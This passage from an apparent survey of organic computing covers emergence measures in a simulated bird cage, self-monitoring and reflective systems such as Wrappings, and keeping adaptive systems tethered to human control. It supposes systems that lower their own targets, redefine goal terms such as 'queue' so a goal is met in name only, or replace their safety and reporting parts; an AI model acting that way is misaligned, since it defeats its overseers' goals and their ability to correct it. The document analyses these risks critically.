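The simulated cage is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with 40 birds, each of which can move one cell per time step. A healthy bird wanders at random until it notices a wounded bird within 15 cells, then heads for it and pecks it when close enough. A healthy bird also follows any bird that is already chasing a wounded one. The wounded bird tries to escape. It starts with 70 to 80 units of energy, loses one with every peck and gains one in each step without a peck. It is healed when it reaches 100 units. If it reaches zero, it dies and the program replaces it with a new bird.

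None of these rules describes a crowd, but one forms because a wounded bird attracts its neighbours, and they attract others too far away to notice the wound. The crowd breaks up when the wounded bird dies.

Richter gave the observer only the birds' positions, their headings and the number of deaths, all of which a camera above the cage could record. From these the observer calculates the relative emergence of the horizontal coordinate, the vertical coordinate and the heading, and locates the centre of the flock. In one run without control, the horizontal emergence rose from about 0.25 to 0.6 or more as a crowd formed, stayed high until the victim died, and then fell. It remained above zero because birds that wander at random are never spread perfectly evenly.

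### What the noise achieved

The controller breaks up a crowd by making a noise at the centre of the flock. Birds in the noisy area run out of it and then ignore wounded birds for five steps, which gives the victim time to recover. This fails if the pursuers run the same way as the victim, because they can attack again once the five steps are over. Noise also drains the birds' energy and can kill them if it is too loud or lasts too long, so the controller cannot leave it on.

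The simplest controller had one fixed rule. It made a noise of set intensity and duration whenever the heading reading reached its threshold or the horizontal and vertical readings both reached theirs. Richter tried 648 combinations of thresholds and noises, with 20 runs for each. The best combination reduced deaths by 73 per cent. Richter then tested controllers that used XCS, the rule-learning method from the traffic-light experiments, to learn which noise to make.

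| Controller | Average deaths over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No control | 336 |
| Best fixed rule | 91 |
| Best fixed rule using only noises available to the learner | 166 |
| Learning controller with 15 possible noise signals | 160 |
| Learning controller that acts only above preset thresholds | 81 |

The best fixed rule used thresholds of 0.2 for both coordinates and 0.3 for the heading, and made a noise of intensity 50, the loudest tested, for five steps. Its success depended heavily on acting early. When Richter raised only the horizontal threshold to 0.3, deaths rose from 91 to 215, and at 0.6 they reached 351, which was worse than no control. This is probably because birds in the middle of a dense crowd cannot leave until those around them have moved, and the loud noise drains their energy while they wait. A quieter noise of intensity 20 was less effective at its best but depended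 less on the threshold, with 177 deaths at 0.2 and 241 at 0.6.

The controller may not have relied much on detecting crowds. The best threshold, 0.2, is below the reading of about 0.25 at which the uncontrolled flock started to crowd, so the controller was probably making noise often, and well before anyone watching the cage would have seen a crowd. The experiment clearly shows that noise saves birds, but it is weaker evidence that a rise in the entropy reading gives enough warning to save them. Mnif and Müller-Schloer had developed a way to get earlier warning by extending each bird's recent path in a straight line to predict where the birds would meet, but Richter left prediction out of the experiments.

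The learning controller had to learn when to make a noise and which noise to make. With 90 possible signals it failed to settle on good rules within a million steps, so Richter reduced the choice to 15, with durations of five to nine steps and intensities of 0 (silence), 10 or 20. After 10,000 steps this controller had done slightly better than the best fixed rule with comparable noises, and after a million steps it had lost 12,210 birds, 31 per cent fewer than that rule's 17,676. It did worse at first, with 23 deaths against 17 in the first thousand steps, and it intervened more than twice as often. Limiting the signals also hurt its performance, because it excluded the loud noise that had made the best fixed rule overall so successful.

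In the last version, the designer set the thresholds and the controller learned only which noise to make once the readings reached them. Richter attributes this version's low death toll to the prior knowledge in those thresholds. But the best thresholds for the two coordinates were only 0.1, which even a scattered flock would usually exceed, so they can't have given the controller much information about crowding. The reward was also changed to favour long intervals between interventions as well as few deaths, which may explain part of the improvement. With the same thresholds as the best fixed rule, this version lost about 101 birds, slightly more than that rule did.

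Richter also let the controller test noises in a copy of the simulation before using them, but this barely helped, partly because the observer's readings leave out the birds' energy. A crowd of healthy birds and a crowd of slightly injured ones can produce the same three readings, even though the same noise affects them differently. A controller that receives only these readings cannot distinguish the two crowds, however long it learns.

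### Different patterns with the same reading

Entropy depends on how unevenly the parts are distributed over the values, but not on which values are common or how close together they are. Suppose 20 birds stand in the leftmost column of the cage and 20 in the rightmost. The entropy of their horizontal position is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if the two groups stood in neighbouring columns in the middle. The birds form a single crowd only in the second arrangement. In the first, the controller would aim its noise at the empty space between the two groups.

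Measuring each coordinate separately can also hide a pattern completely. If thirty birds lined up along the diagonal of the cage, each row and column would contain exactly one bird. Both readings would be zero, although anyone looking at the cage would see the line.

Richter makes the same criticism with a smaller example. Five birds on a grid of nine cells can be arranged in several quite different ways that all have a relative emergence of 0.136, so in theory entropy alone cannot distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones. Richter argues that this caused few problems in practice because the simulated birds always gather around a wounded one and so never form most of the misleading patterns.

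To check this, Richter built a second observer specifically for the cage. It divided the grid into nine squares and reported the density of birds in the most crowded one, a more direct measure of crowding. The learning controller did better overall with the entropy readings than with the density readings, although perhaps not at the beginning, so the ambiguity was tolerable in this cage. This is less reassuring for a system whose behaviour nobody has studied, because Richter had to know how the birds behave to dismiss the misleading patterns.

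### Comparing the system with a reference

One way to improve the measure is to compare the current distribution with a reference distribution, such as the system's normal state. Fisch, Jänicke and colleagues (2010), in *Quantitative Emergence – A Refined Approach Based on Divergence Measures*, took this route, and presented it as a generalisation of the entropy method in *Divergence Measures as a Generalised Approach to Quantitative Emergence* (2011). The best-known divergence measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

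*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ⱼ log₂(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ),

where *p* is the current distribution and *q* the reference. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

If the reference is a perfectly even spread, the formula reduces to *H*ₘₐₓ − *H*, the original definition of emergence, and again gives 1.15 bits for the crowded pen. But the user can now choose a different reference, which is useful when the normal state is uneven. For example, if hens usually stand near their feeding troughs, doing so need not set off an alarm.

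A divergence can also detect changes that leave the entropy the same. If the crowd of 34 animals moves from one zone to another, leaving two behind, the entropy stays at 0.85 bits, but the divergence between the old and new distributions is about 3.3 bits. For continuous attributes, the divergence uses an integral instead of a sum, so the observer does not have to divide the pen into zones whose boundaries affect the result.

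Some of the original problems remain. With fixed zones, a move to the neighbouring zone produces the same divergence as a move to the far end of the pen. The measure also has no upper limit and becomes infinite if even one animal enters a zone that was empty in the reference. Somebody also has to choose the reference, and if a harmful pattern was already present when the observer recorded the "normal" state, that pattern will look normal from then on.

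*Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime* (Tomforde, Kantert and Sick, 2017) applies the idea to the messages that parts of a system exchange. It assumes that parts must communicate to reorganise, so an unexpected change in the pattern of messages indicates that they are reorganising. The observer needs only the sender, recipient, size and time of each message, so it can monitor machines that belong to different owners without knowing their internal states, their strategies or what the messages mean. An earlier method from the same group required the observer to know which messages concerned the system's organisation.

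The Kullback–Leibler divergence usually changes when the two distributions swap places, so Tomforde and colleagues average the two results. They suggest comparing each period both with the one just before it and with a fixed reference from the start of operation. The first comparison reveals sudden changes but can miss a slow drift, while the second reveals the drift but makes oscillations harder to spot.

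Tomforde and colleagues give the example of a road network in which junctions arrange green waves among themselves. Most of the time the junctions exchange only short messages to confirm that their neighbours are still working. Around midday, when the main flow of commuters turns from inbound to outbound, they negotiate new green waves. This changes the message pattern, so the divergence should rise. The researchers reason through this example without simulating it, so the method still needs a test of how often it raises false alarms. A faulty junction that keeps repeating its messages, for example, would also change the pattern. Tomforde and colleagues point out that the method would miss a case in which all the parts meet at regular intervals and settle the system's structure by broadcasting to everyone. Every period then looks like the last, even if the parts agree on a completely new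 structure each time.

Researchers have not agreed on one measure of emergence, or even on whether a higher score should mean more order or less. Tomforde and colleagues' survey includes a method by Gershenson and Fernández that equates emergence with entropy and self-organisation with a fall in entropy. A crowd of chickens would score high on emergence by Mnif and Müller-Schloer's definition and low by this one. An operator who reads "emergence 0.8" on a display needs to know which definition the designers used.

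Others have tried to make the definition independent of the observer's purposes. Polani, in *Emergence, Intrinsic Structure of Information, and Agenthood*, looks for emergence in the way information is structured within the system, over time or between its components. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, start from observations written as a string of zeros and ones and ask how closely models of increasing complexity can describe it. If the fit improves in several sudden jumps as complexity increases, the data have structure at several levels, which Bédard and Bergeron take as the hallmark of emergence. The method uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No general procedure can compute this length, so a supervisor would have to use approximations. The string also contains only what somebody chose to record.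 If the camera above the cage records positions but not injuries, no analysis of its data is certain to reveal which birds are hurt.

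## Systems that monitor and model themselves

Designers can add a sensor when monitoring misses something in a system they know. This is harder when the system keeps changing after delivery, because the measurements they chose may not cover the parts and behaviour it has acquired since. In *Systems Engineering for Organic Computing*, Bellman, Landauer and Nelson (2008) concluded that a system which redesigns itself must include the instruments needed to observe it. It has to adjust these instruments as it changes, keep descriptions of its own parts, and use both to inform people of its state.

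### Why an artificial system needs a tether

Bellman and two colleagues took organisms as their model. In conventional engineering, designers decide which parts may interact and try to prevent all other interactions. They describe organisms as permissive, meaning that any variation or interaction may occur unless the organism or its species has learned that it does harm. This gives an organism many options when conditions change, but it works only if something detects and suppresses the harmful results. Evolution does much of this by eliminating failures over many generations. A city has only one traffic network and cannot let it fail just to learn from the failure, so Bellman and colleagues want engineers to take on evolution's role, using simulations and experience with similar systems.

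They also point out two limits of the comparison with organisms. An organism grows out of its surroundings, so its senses suit them. An engineered system is "alien" to the place where it works, and its designers have to supply the models and sensors that evolution would have provided.

The other difference is that people deploy an engineered system to achieve something other than its own survival, so it must always remain "tethered" to them, meaning that they can monitor it and shape it according to their goals. Bellman and colleagues expect the system to act with some independence and to negotiate some questions with its engineers, but people still need access to the internal state of its sensors, actuators and decision processes. The system should also retain information about what its parts are for, because the original engineers will probably not be available throughout its life.

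This argument about what people need is hard to dispute. A self-organising system doesn't automatically report to anyone, so engineers have to build the reporting in. It is less obvious that the system should observe itself, since an outside observer could do it. Bellman and colleagues argue that it should, because instruments fixed at design time become outdated as the system keeps changing.

### How much to measure

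Textbook diagrams of feedback control rest on the assumption that engineers can measure the relevant signals. Bellman and colleagues ask what kind of information is needed, and how much, when a system changes its own structure.

Measuring everything does not work, because instruments can disturb what they measure and use resources that the system needs for its task. In a wireless network with many moving devices, for example, messages that track the devices' locations can use up the capacity meant for users' messages. Detailed measurements are also of little use without equally detailed models for interpreting them. Physicists don't follow every molecule in a gas, because pressure and temperature usually describe its behaviour well enough.

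Bellman and colleagues therefore recommend placing most instruments at the level of such averages. But averages can become misleading when a new pattern emerges, and local measurements inside a fluid may not reveal that its flow is turning turbulent. So the system has to check whether its high-level models still fit and collect more detail when they don't. For instance, if a junction's average delay rises although traffic is light, the system could start recording each lane separately.

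The controller in Richter's architecture can already change what its observer samples. Bellman and colleagues also want the system to create new instruments as its structure changes. For example, when five junctions form a green wave, it becomes useful to measure the share of cars that pass all five without stopping, which was not useful for any single junction before. However, they do not expect a system to invent new kinds of external interface, and they leave developers to provide a rich initial set. A system whose detectors do not respond to bicycles, for instance, cannot count cyclists by combining the detectors' readings in new ways.

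A system that observes itself also has a poor view of the whole. Bellman and colleagues illustrate this with Langton's ant, a simulation on a grid of white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and it reverses the colour of each square it leaves. Its path looks chaotic until, after about ten thousand steps, it begins to build a regular "highway" that continues forever. An outside observer sees the highway at once, but the ant can access only one square at a time. Inside a large system, an emergent pattern may likewise appear only as related changes at many separate monitors.

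Organisms often manage without seeing the whole pattern. A walking animal starts with a rough gait and corrects it as the ground changes, rather than computing the position of every muscle in advance. One animal can also warn another of a danger that the other has missed. So even in the biological cases that inspired the proposal, self-observation works better with help from outside.

### From monitoring to reflection

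Measurements help with control only if the system can compare them with its goals. In one form of this comparison, which Bellman and colleagues call model-deficiency analysis, the system looks for places where its behaviour does not match its goals and tries to find which of its models caused the mismatch. If a junction's model predicts a delay of 30 seconds and the detectors show 50, the model may overestimate how many cars can cross in one green phase. Someone still has to define good performance, a task that Bellman and colleagues consider even harder than representing the goals.

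A system can monitor itself without reflection. A thermostat, for example, can monitor an internal state and respond to it, but it does not reason about itself. Reflection, in a definition that follows the computer scientist Pattie Maes, means reasoning about oneself, acting on oneself, or both. To do this, a computer needs descriptions of its own resources that it can interpret, including their limitations and the conditions they need.

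An ordinary thermostat switches the heater on when the room is too cold. A reflective thermostat might also store a model of the heater, which states that it warms the room by two degrees an hour when the windows are shut. If the temperature kept falling with the heater on, the thermostat could infer that a window was open or the heater had failed. It could then show its owner a possible reason for the cold along with the temperature.

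In *Self-Aware Systems NEED Models at Run-Time*, Landauer (2016) treats reflection as including the ability to change even the criteria for success when the environment changes. A system with this ability could stop doing what people want. A thermostat that lowered its target to 15 degrees because it could not reach 20 would meet its goal but leave its owner cold. The 2008 design reduces this danger by requiring negotiation with the developers before goals change.

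Bellman and colleagues also want systems to experiment when they have resources to spare. A lizard can dart into a hole when a person approaches because it has already explored the area and knows the hole is the right size. Similarly, a machine could repeat an action under slightly different conditions to see whether the result changes, or test the limits of its parts before an emergency. It could also keep analysing its own state and resource use, which Bellman and colleagues call "continual contemplation".

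Such experiments would improve the models that people use to predict the system, but on a real road they would also affect drivers. Bellman and colleagues suggest testing limits in safe situations, as animals do in play. A traffic engineer would still have to specify which situations are safe and which limits no experiment may cross.

### How Wrappings works

Bellman and Landauer proposed building reflective systems with Wrappings, a software design they had been developing since the 1990s. In an ordinary program, one piece of code calls another by name, which specifies both what is to be done and how to do it. A program built with Wrappings instead "poses a problem", and the system searches for a "resource" that can deal with it. Every part of the system that does anything counts as a resource.

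Wrapping knowledge bases store the descriptions of these resources. For each use of a resource, a Wrapping describes whether the resource can address a particular problem in the current context, when it is appropriate, why it might be a good choice, and how to apply it. Developers usually write these descriptions, and the system does not work out the links between problems and resources itself. Programs called problem managers read the descriptions, then select and apply the resources.

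The two main problem managers are the Coordination Manager, which keeps the system running, and the Study Manager, which organises the work on each problem. The Coordination Manager establishes the context, then repeatedly takes a problem, has it studied, and uses the result to update the context. Landauer and Bellman (2015) describe the Study Manager's steps in detail in *System Development at Run Time*.

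Suppose that one of Prothmann's junctions used Wrappings and had three ways to obtain a signal plan: a search with the traffic simulator, a search with the delay formula, and a stored default plan. Traffic from the north suddenly increases at 7.40 a.m. The Coordination Manager poses the problem "find a signal plan", together with the current flows and a deadline of ten seconds. The Study Manager then goes through the following steps:

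1. **Match resources.** It finds all three resources, because their Wrappings list this problem.
2. **Resolve resources.** It rules out the simulator search, which needs several minutes according to its Wrapping.
3. **Select a resource.** It prefers the formula search to the default plan, because the formula takes current traffic into account.
4. **Adapt the resource.** It fills in the flows, the minimum green times and the maximum cycle length.
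5. **Advise the poser.** It notifies whoever posed the problem, which may be a person or another part of the system, which resource it has chosen and how it has set it up.
6. **Apply the resource.** It runs the search and obtains a plan.
7. **Assess the results.** It checks whether the search succeeded. If not, it may pose a new problem, such as finding the cause of the failure.

The Coordination Manager then adds the new plan to the context and takes the next problem.

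The managers are resources too, with Wrappings of their own, and each of the seven steps is itself a problem that the system poses. Engineers can therefore replace any step just as they would replace the formula search. For example, they could add a matching program that calls a more sophisticated planner when no resource fits. The system would never finish if every step led to seven more, so Landauer and Bellman provide a default resource for each step, which does the work unless another resource supersedes it.

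This design makes it easier to see why the system did something. The system can record all its activity, down to a level of detail that engineers choose, as a series of problems, contexts and resources. An engineer can then find out that the junction did not use the simulator because the deadline ruled it out, whereas an ordinary log might list only the functions that ran. But the recorded reasons depend on the Wrappings, which can be wrong. If a developer has wrongly described the formula as suitable for lights that extend their green phases, the log will give that as a reason for using it.

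### A system without privileged parts

Landauer and Bellman object to designs that add adaptation as an external layer of control. Such a layer can change the system below it but usually cannot analyse and improve itself, so a large part of the combined system stays fixed. They accept that engineers often have no alternative when they start from existing software. In a Wrappings system, by contrast, any part can be replaced, including those that manage adaptation.

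This makes the system more flexible but could weaken human control, because the part that reports to people or enforces a safety limit can also be replaced. Anyone using Wrappings at a real junction would probably want to keep the safety checks outside the adaptive system's control, as Prothmann did.

Landauer and Bellman also propose systems that run by interpreting models of themselves and change their behaviour by changing those models. Because the model is the program, no separately written code can become inconsistent with it, which removes one common source of error. The model can still be wrong about the world, for example if it contains an outdated estimate of traffic.

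Even an accurate description of the program does not show everything it will do. Langton's ant follows two short rules, but people discovered the repeating path it eventually builds, called a highway, by running it. Landauer and Bellman therefore want systems to search their own activity records for recurring patterns. One method, grammatical inference, looks for rules that could have produced a sequence of events. It is harder to apply when many activities overlap, and Landauer and Bellman judged the existing methods for such cases too weak or too slow.

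### What they had built

In 2008 Bellman and colleagues reported using Wrappings for several small but difficult integration tasks and for some larger systems. One system had 48 resources and evaluated how new technology would affect a rapid-response system. They concluded that engineers could assemble even fairly complicated systems quickly if they understood the parts and the behaviour they expected. This is useful evidence about integration, but not about unexpected behaviour.

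They had also built programs that modelled some of their own behaviour, and a word-identification program that created its own symbols. But they had not yet made symbol-creating systems reflective. Other programs could rewrite the descriptions of some of their own parts, but not yet the processes.

*Know thyself*, a 2014 paper on self-reflection in technical systems by Tomforde, Hähner and colleagues, describes another test of Wrappings. In this case study, CARS, different cars had to reach a goal under constraints such as low energy consumption. The constraints could conflict and could change during the test. Each car started without knowledge of its own characteristics and had to learn a model of itself. The test showed that reflection was a possible way to handle conflicting objectives. However, engineers had to organise the web of reflective processes by hand for each application, so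 the system had little autonomy in how it reflected.

In *Autonomous Computational Partners*, Landauer (2024) considers the integration of resources largely solved and sees plausible approaches to creating models. For the hardest problem, managing the representations in which a system describes itself and its surroundings, he sees only possible beginnings. Wrappings mainly addresses resource integration, the easiest of the three, while people who want to follow what a system is doing depend heavily on the other two. Landauer proposes, but had not yet run, a simple experiment in which hospital monitors would adjust how they represent a patient's measurements as conditions change, under strict medical supervision.

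### When people are out of reach

The same paper considers machines in remote, hazardous or hostile places, where people may be unable to communicate with them in time to help. This weakens human control, because nobody can correct such a machine at the moment it makes a mistake. Landauer still wants people to be able to predict what the machine is likely to do, follow what it is doing, and understand why.

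Designers then have to build in some of the control before the mission. They can specify guarantees about behaviour, ranging from "must do" to "must not do", and adjust them to different contexts. They can also have the system check itself against its specification while it runs and shut down most of its processes when conditions become too dangerous. Landauer also proposes "integrity fences" between models, which check the correctness and amount of data passing through them and can close like a ship's bulkheads to stop a fault from spreading.

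An audit trail lets people regain some control after the system has acted. Landauer wants it to record the options the system rejected, its reasons, and the likely consequences of choosing differently. Engineers could use it to correct the system before its next mission, but not to prevent damage already done. Landauer also concedes that problems such as bad models and unforeseen circumstances can be mitigated but never solved, and that at some level of complexity the machine must contact people for help.

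### Later designs for self-aware systems

Tomforde and colleagues extended the observer/controller architecture to support reflection. A reaction layer handles ordinary operation, and an adaptation layer modifies it when new situations arise. A reflection layer above them decides whether to change their parameters, algorithms or structure. A further layer exchanges information with other systems and, in some applications, with people. Each layer has an observer, a controller and a store of models.

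One example is a road between two junctions where more cars enter than leave. The missing cars may have parked, or an accident may be holding them up. The junctions could compare their counts over time and build a model of the parking spaces, including an estimate of how certain the model is. To detect an accident, the system would then have to recognise that parking no longer explains the difference.

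Tomforde and colleagues want systems to define new goals, and even new classes of goals, without human control or supervision. This is difficult to reconcile with keeping them under human control. In their fairly harmless traffic example, the goal at a junction would be short waiting times in light traffic and high throughput in heavy traffic. A city could approve in advance both goals and the rule for switching between them, but not a new class of goals that nobody had thought of. In their design, people may take part in reflection as additional sources of knowledge, which is a much weaker role than setting the goals.

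They also warn that reflection can make performance worse, so the reflection layer must weigh the possible gains and risks of each change and respect strict limits wherever a loss of performance would be unacceptable. Their paper proposes an architecture and a research programme but does not test them, so these are requirements for future systems.

Peter Lewis, a computer scientist at Ontario Tech University, and his colleagues have developed a different framework, which borrows from psychology. As Gill (2018), in *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems*, explains, it distinguishes five levels of self-awareness. At a road junction, they could work as follows:

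- A stimulus-aware controller responds to a car at a detector.
- An interaction-aware controller also learns how its actions affect neighbouring junctions.
- A time-aware controller uses past traffic or predicts future traffic.
- A goal-aware controller can reason about its current objective, such as shorter delays.
- A meta-self-aware controller monitors its own awareness and can decide whether a particular level is worth its cost.

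Engineers can combine the levels they need. They are supposed to build these abilities into the whole system instead of adding them as a separate management layer, which is close to Landauer and Bellman's view. None of the levels requires consciousness or feelings.

Lewis later worked with Stefan Sarkadi on an architecture for a "reflective agent", a program that can examine its own behaviour and learning. Their paper on it, *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites earlier work on Wrappings. *Self-awareness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Esterle, Dutt and colleagues, 2023) lists eight flows of information and control that designers can choose from. Some let the agent take account of social norms and new user preferences, test possible actions in an internal simulation, or examine whether its current goals and ways of learning still serve it well.

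The flow most directly relevant to human control allows the agent to block an action it was about to take. This could let people place a prohibition between a decision and its execution. But the agent would have to recognise the prohibited action in time, which would depend on its models. Lewis thinks the largest remaining task is to find methods that learn such models without supervision, in a complex environment, and in a form that both people and machines can interpret. Landauer identified a similar gap a year later.

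### The cost of a self-model

Esterle and colleagues warn that self-awareness uses extra resources and energy and can reduce performance. This overhead is easy to see in a Wrappings system, where a simple function call can turn into the seven steps of the Study Manager.

Landauer and Bellman suggest two remedies. The system can store and reuse the results of earlier selections, although this helps less when the context changes quickly. Engineers can also use partial evaluation, which works out in advance any decision that always has the same result. If only one resource can ever address a problem, the system can check that the resource applies and run it directly. This saves time but bypasses most of the Study Manager, presumably including the step that notifies people of what is about to happen. Engineers who want a complete record would have to add that step to the shortened version.

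Reflection also takes time, which matters in an emergency. Esterle and colleagues describe systems in which a fast loop reacts to events while a slower one considers possible future outcomes. Bellman and colleagues give the example of a threatened crayfish, which flips its tail within about ten milliseconds, in no particular direction, while a slower process works out where it should swim. This arrangement keeps a slow self-model from delaying urgent responses, but it also means the self-model cannot prevent a bad urgent response.

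Self-modelling may sometimes offset part of the overhead it adds. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained neural networks to predict their own internal states as well as perform their main task. The networks became simpler and used their parameters more efficiently, and the effect grew when the training put more weight on self-prediction. The simplification also made the networks easier to predict. However, a network that can predict its internal states does not necessarily produce a description that an operator can read.

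### Who monitors the self-monitor?

A self-monitor can also fail, and if a second monitor has to check the first, a third has to check the second, and so on without end. Self-models have a similar problem because a complete model of the system would have to include the model itself, which would have to include another copy, and so on.

This regress is less serious for program code than it looks, because a program can obtain and use a complete copy of its own text without an infinite series of copies, a long-established result in computability theory. *Machine Self-Reference*, a research page at the University of Delaware, describes self-reference as a control structure comparable to "if-then-else".

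Physical systems face a stricter limit. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves that adding powers of observation or control to a supervisory part cannot give it a complete representation of the whole system. The two results are compatible, since a junction controller may contain every line of its own program and still have no information about a corroded detector cable.

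Engineers can answer that they don't need a complete self-model, only one good enough for the task. Wrappings also stops the regress in practice, because its default resources run without further reflection. This guarantees that the system can act, but not that the default resources are correct.

Another reply is that a system can observe itself in stages. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, argue that in living things the passage of time turns apparently circular self-reference into a process of development. Similarly, a controller can review its decisions from the previous minute, then examine that review a minute later, which removes the logical circle. But if the same faulty detector supplies the data every time, later reviews may repeat the original error.

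Recent work on language models suggests that repeated self-examination has this weakness. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) reports that models which repeatedly evaluated their own reasoning in isolation tended to rephrase their earlier conclusions without improving them. A single check against something independent helped temporarily. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) starts from a similar finding and describes a system in which several judges examine an answer. If they reject it, their reasons become constraints on the next attempt, which gives the model new information.

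These experiments concern text, whereas a controller with working sensors constantly receives new information. Still, they support the view that a self-monitor needs some evidence it did not produce itself. People can provide that evidence only if they see more than the system's own reports. If the corroded cable makes a busy lane look empty, the controller will register the lane as empty, and the engineer reading its display will believe it is. An occasional count by hand, or a camera independent of the controller, would reveal the mistake.

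## A shared language for states and goals

A system's record of its own activity helps people only if they understand the terms in it. Suppose a traffic system finds that a combination of flows at nine junctions often precedes a jam, and stores it as S47. Its log may then list S47 as the reason for a new signal plan. That entry could be accurate but useless to an engineer. Bellman and colleagues expected self-organising systems to form such concepts, and concluded that a system must be able to explain its symbols to people as well as use them. Otherwise people could not monitor the system, predict what it will do, or discuss its goals with it.

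### A cell's symbol for starvation

Bellman and colleagues took their premise from a 1975 article by the biochemist Gordon Tomkins, who distinguished two ways cells regulate themselves. In simple regulation, the molecules that control a process also take part in the cell's metabolism, so conditions inside the cell change with the food supply. In complex regulation, a separate molecule represents the state of the environment. For example, when the bacterium *E. coli* runs out of carbon sources such as glucose, it accumulates cyclic AMP. This molecule is not chemically related to glucose, and Tomkins called it a symbol of carbon starvation.

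Such a symbol gives the cell time, because the level of cyclic AMP changes quickly while the processes it controls stay protected for a while. During that time, a starving bacterium can grow flagella, the filaments it swims with, and move elsewhere. Bellman and colleagues saw this as the first step towards planning, because an organism that responds to an internal symbol instead of the event itself can delay its response.

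Cyclic AMP can also carry information between cells. Slime-mould amoebae live separately until they starve, then release cyclic AMP, which draws them together into a single multicellular body. Bellman and colleagues wanted machines to do something similar, with the symbols a system uses to regulate itself also helping people to coordinate with it.

But the amoebae can respond to the signal because they have all inherited the same machinery. Other organisms use cyclic AMP differently. Shimizu's *Regulation Systems of Bacteria such as Escherichia coli* (2013) reports that it signals carbon starvation in *E. coli* but not in yeast. In yeast its effect can be nearly the opposite. *Glucose, Nitrogen, and Phosphate Repletion in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that when yeast cells starved of nitrogen or phosphate received cyclic AMP without the missing nutrient, the activity of their genes changed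 much as it did in cells that received the nutrient as well. The correlations were 0.79 for nitrogen and 0.87 for phosphate.

The symbol can be hard for specialists to interpret, even in *E. coli*. *A Comparative Analysis of Industrial Escherichia coli K–12 and B Strains* reports high levels of cyclic AMP in one strain although glucose was available, perhaps because this strain always has more of it. A symbol can also have more than one meaning. Tomkins paired another molecule, ppGpp, with shortages of nitrogen or amino acids, but *The regulatory effects of (p)ppGpp and indole on cAMP synthesis* says it also regulates the response to carbon starvation.

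One of Shimizu's examples is closer to a machine that changes itself. *E. coli* can gauge how fast it is breaking down sugar from the concentration of a single intermediate product, because that product activates an enzyme that acts later in the same process. In mutants with a defect in that enzyme, the concentration may no longer reflect the rate. Similarly, S47 might stop predicting jams once the traffic system has reorganised its junctions, even though the label still appears in the log.

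So the biology is a good argument for internal symbols but, as Bellman and colleagues recognised, it gives little reason to expect that outsiders will understand them. People can often work out what another person means because they are alike, and some distress calls are recognisable even across mammal species. An organic system shares no evolutionary history with its engineers and may share little of their working environment. Bellman and colleagues suggested that people and systems might have to develop a common language together, and that both would change in the process.

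### Three cycles of revision

They proposed three cycles for this, one each for languages, models and goals. In each, developers supply a first version, and the system uses it, checks whether it is adequate, and changes it if necessary.

| Cycle | Developers supply | The system uses this to | Condition for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Initial languages | Record what happens around it and inside it | The system finds the language inadequate |
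| Models | Initial notations | Write down its models | The system finds the notation inadequate |
| Goals | Initial goals | Decide what to pursue, by reasoning about its models | The system finds the goals inadequate or inconsistent, and negotiates with developers |

For traffic junctions, developers might start with terms for flow, queue and delay, and a notation that describes each junction separately. The system might then detect that this notation cannot express a queue that reaches back and blocks the next junction, and add a way to link the two junctions.

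Bellman and colleagues left the languages open because programming and specification notations are usually too precise for what designers know at the start. Designers then have to make decisions before they have the information to make them well. If the system operates for a while first, it can collect some of that information and present it to them.

Only the third cycle requires negotiation. For the other two, Bellman and colleagues wanted the system to tell people what it had changed. The system could therefore change what a goal means without negotiation, because goals are made of terms that the language cycle can redefine. Suppose a city's goal is that no queue exceeds ten cars, and the system redefines "queue" to include only stationary cars because this improves its predictions. A line of 25 crawling cars now satisfies the goal, although the goal's wording has not changed. Developers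 could prevent this by treating a change to any term in a goal as a change to the goal itself, but the proposal does not include such a rule.

### Little languages and missing words

Bellman and colleagues preferred a collection of "little languages", each suited to one kind of subject, because they did not believe any single language could describe everything important about a complex environment. A traffic system could have one for signal timing, another for vehicle movement, and a third for equipment faults. They also wanted the system to describe the same thing in several languages at once, at different levels of detail, and to compare how well each worked for a given problem. Wrappings, their method for matching problems with resources, would connect the languages.

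This could make the system easier to understand, since a technician who repairs detectors would need only the language for faults. But the languages have to define shared concepts the same way. Ten languages form 45 pairs, and any pair that shares a concept can define it inconsistently. If "blocked" means a broken detector in one language and a standing queue in another, an engineer who reads both may draw the wrong conclusion.

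Model-deficiency analysis, the search for the model responsible for a mismatch between behaviour and goals, would reveal the need for a new language. Sometimes changing a number in the model is enough, but in other cases the model lacks a relationship, such as the effect of one junction's queue on the next. In the hardest case, the language has no term for the problem.

The system must describe its goals and behaviour in its own language to compare them, so it may miss a failure that the language cannot describe. Suppose the goal is short waits for all road users, but the language covers only motor vehicles. Cyclists could wait five minutes at every light, and the analysis would find no mismatch. Bellman and colleagues recognised that the language must be adequate for the analysis and saw this as a reason to develop better languages. But here the first sign of trouble would probably be a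 cyclist's complaint, so the system also needs a way for people to report problems it cannot yet represent.

### Why a fixed set of symbols gets stuck

Bellman and Landauer gave a more formal reason for expecting systems to need new symbols in their "get-stuck" theorems. They defined a symbol system as a finite set of basic symbols and a finite set of ways to combine them, each of which joins a fixed number of parts. So the number of expressions of each length is limited. As the environment becomes more complex, an adequate description eventually becomes too long to process in the time available, and the only remedy is to change the symbol system.

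For simple strings of symbols, the arithmetic is short. With *k* symbols there are at most *k*ⁿ strings of length *n*, so telling *N* situations apart requires a length of at least

*n* = log *N* / log *k*.

A system with ten symbols needs strings of length 12 to distinguish a trillion situations, since there are only 100 billion strings of length 11. With a hundred symbols, it needs only length 6, since 100⁶ is a trillion. Bellman and Landauer's expressions are trees instead of strings, which allows more expressions for a given number of symbols, but the number is still limited.

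The required length grows slowly with the number of situations, but the number of situations grows very fast with the size of the system. With ten symbols, strings must be 80 symbols long to distinguish the 10⁸⁰ joint configurations of twenty junctions, and 2,000 long for 500 junctions. Using a hundred symbols would reduce the 2,000 to 1,000, still far too long for anyone to read. Getting the length back to 12 would take about 10¹⁶⁷ symbols.

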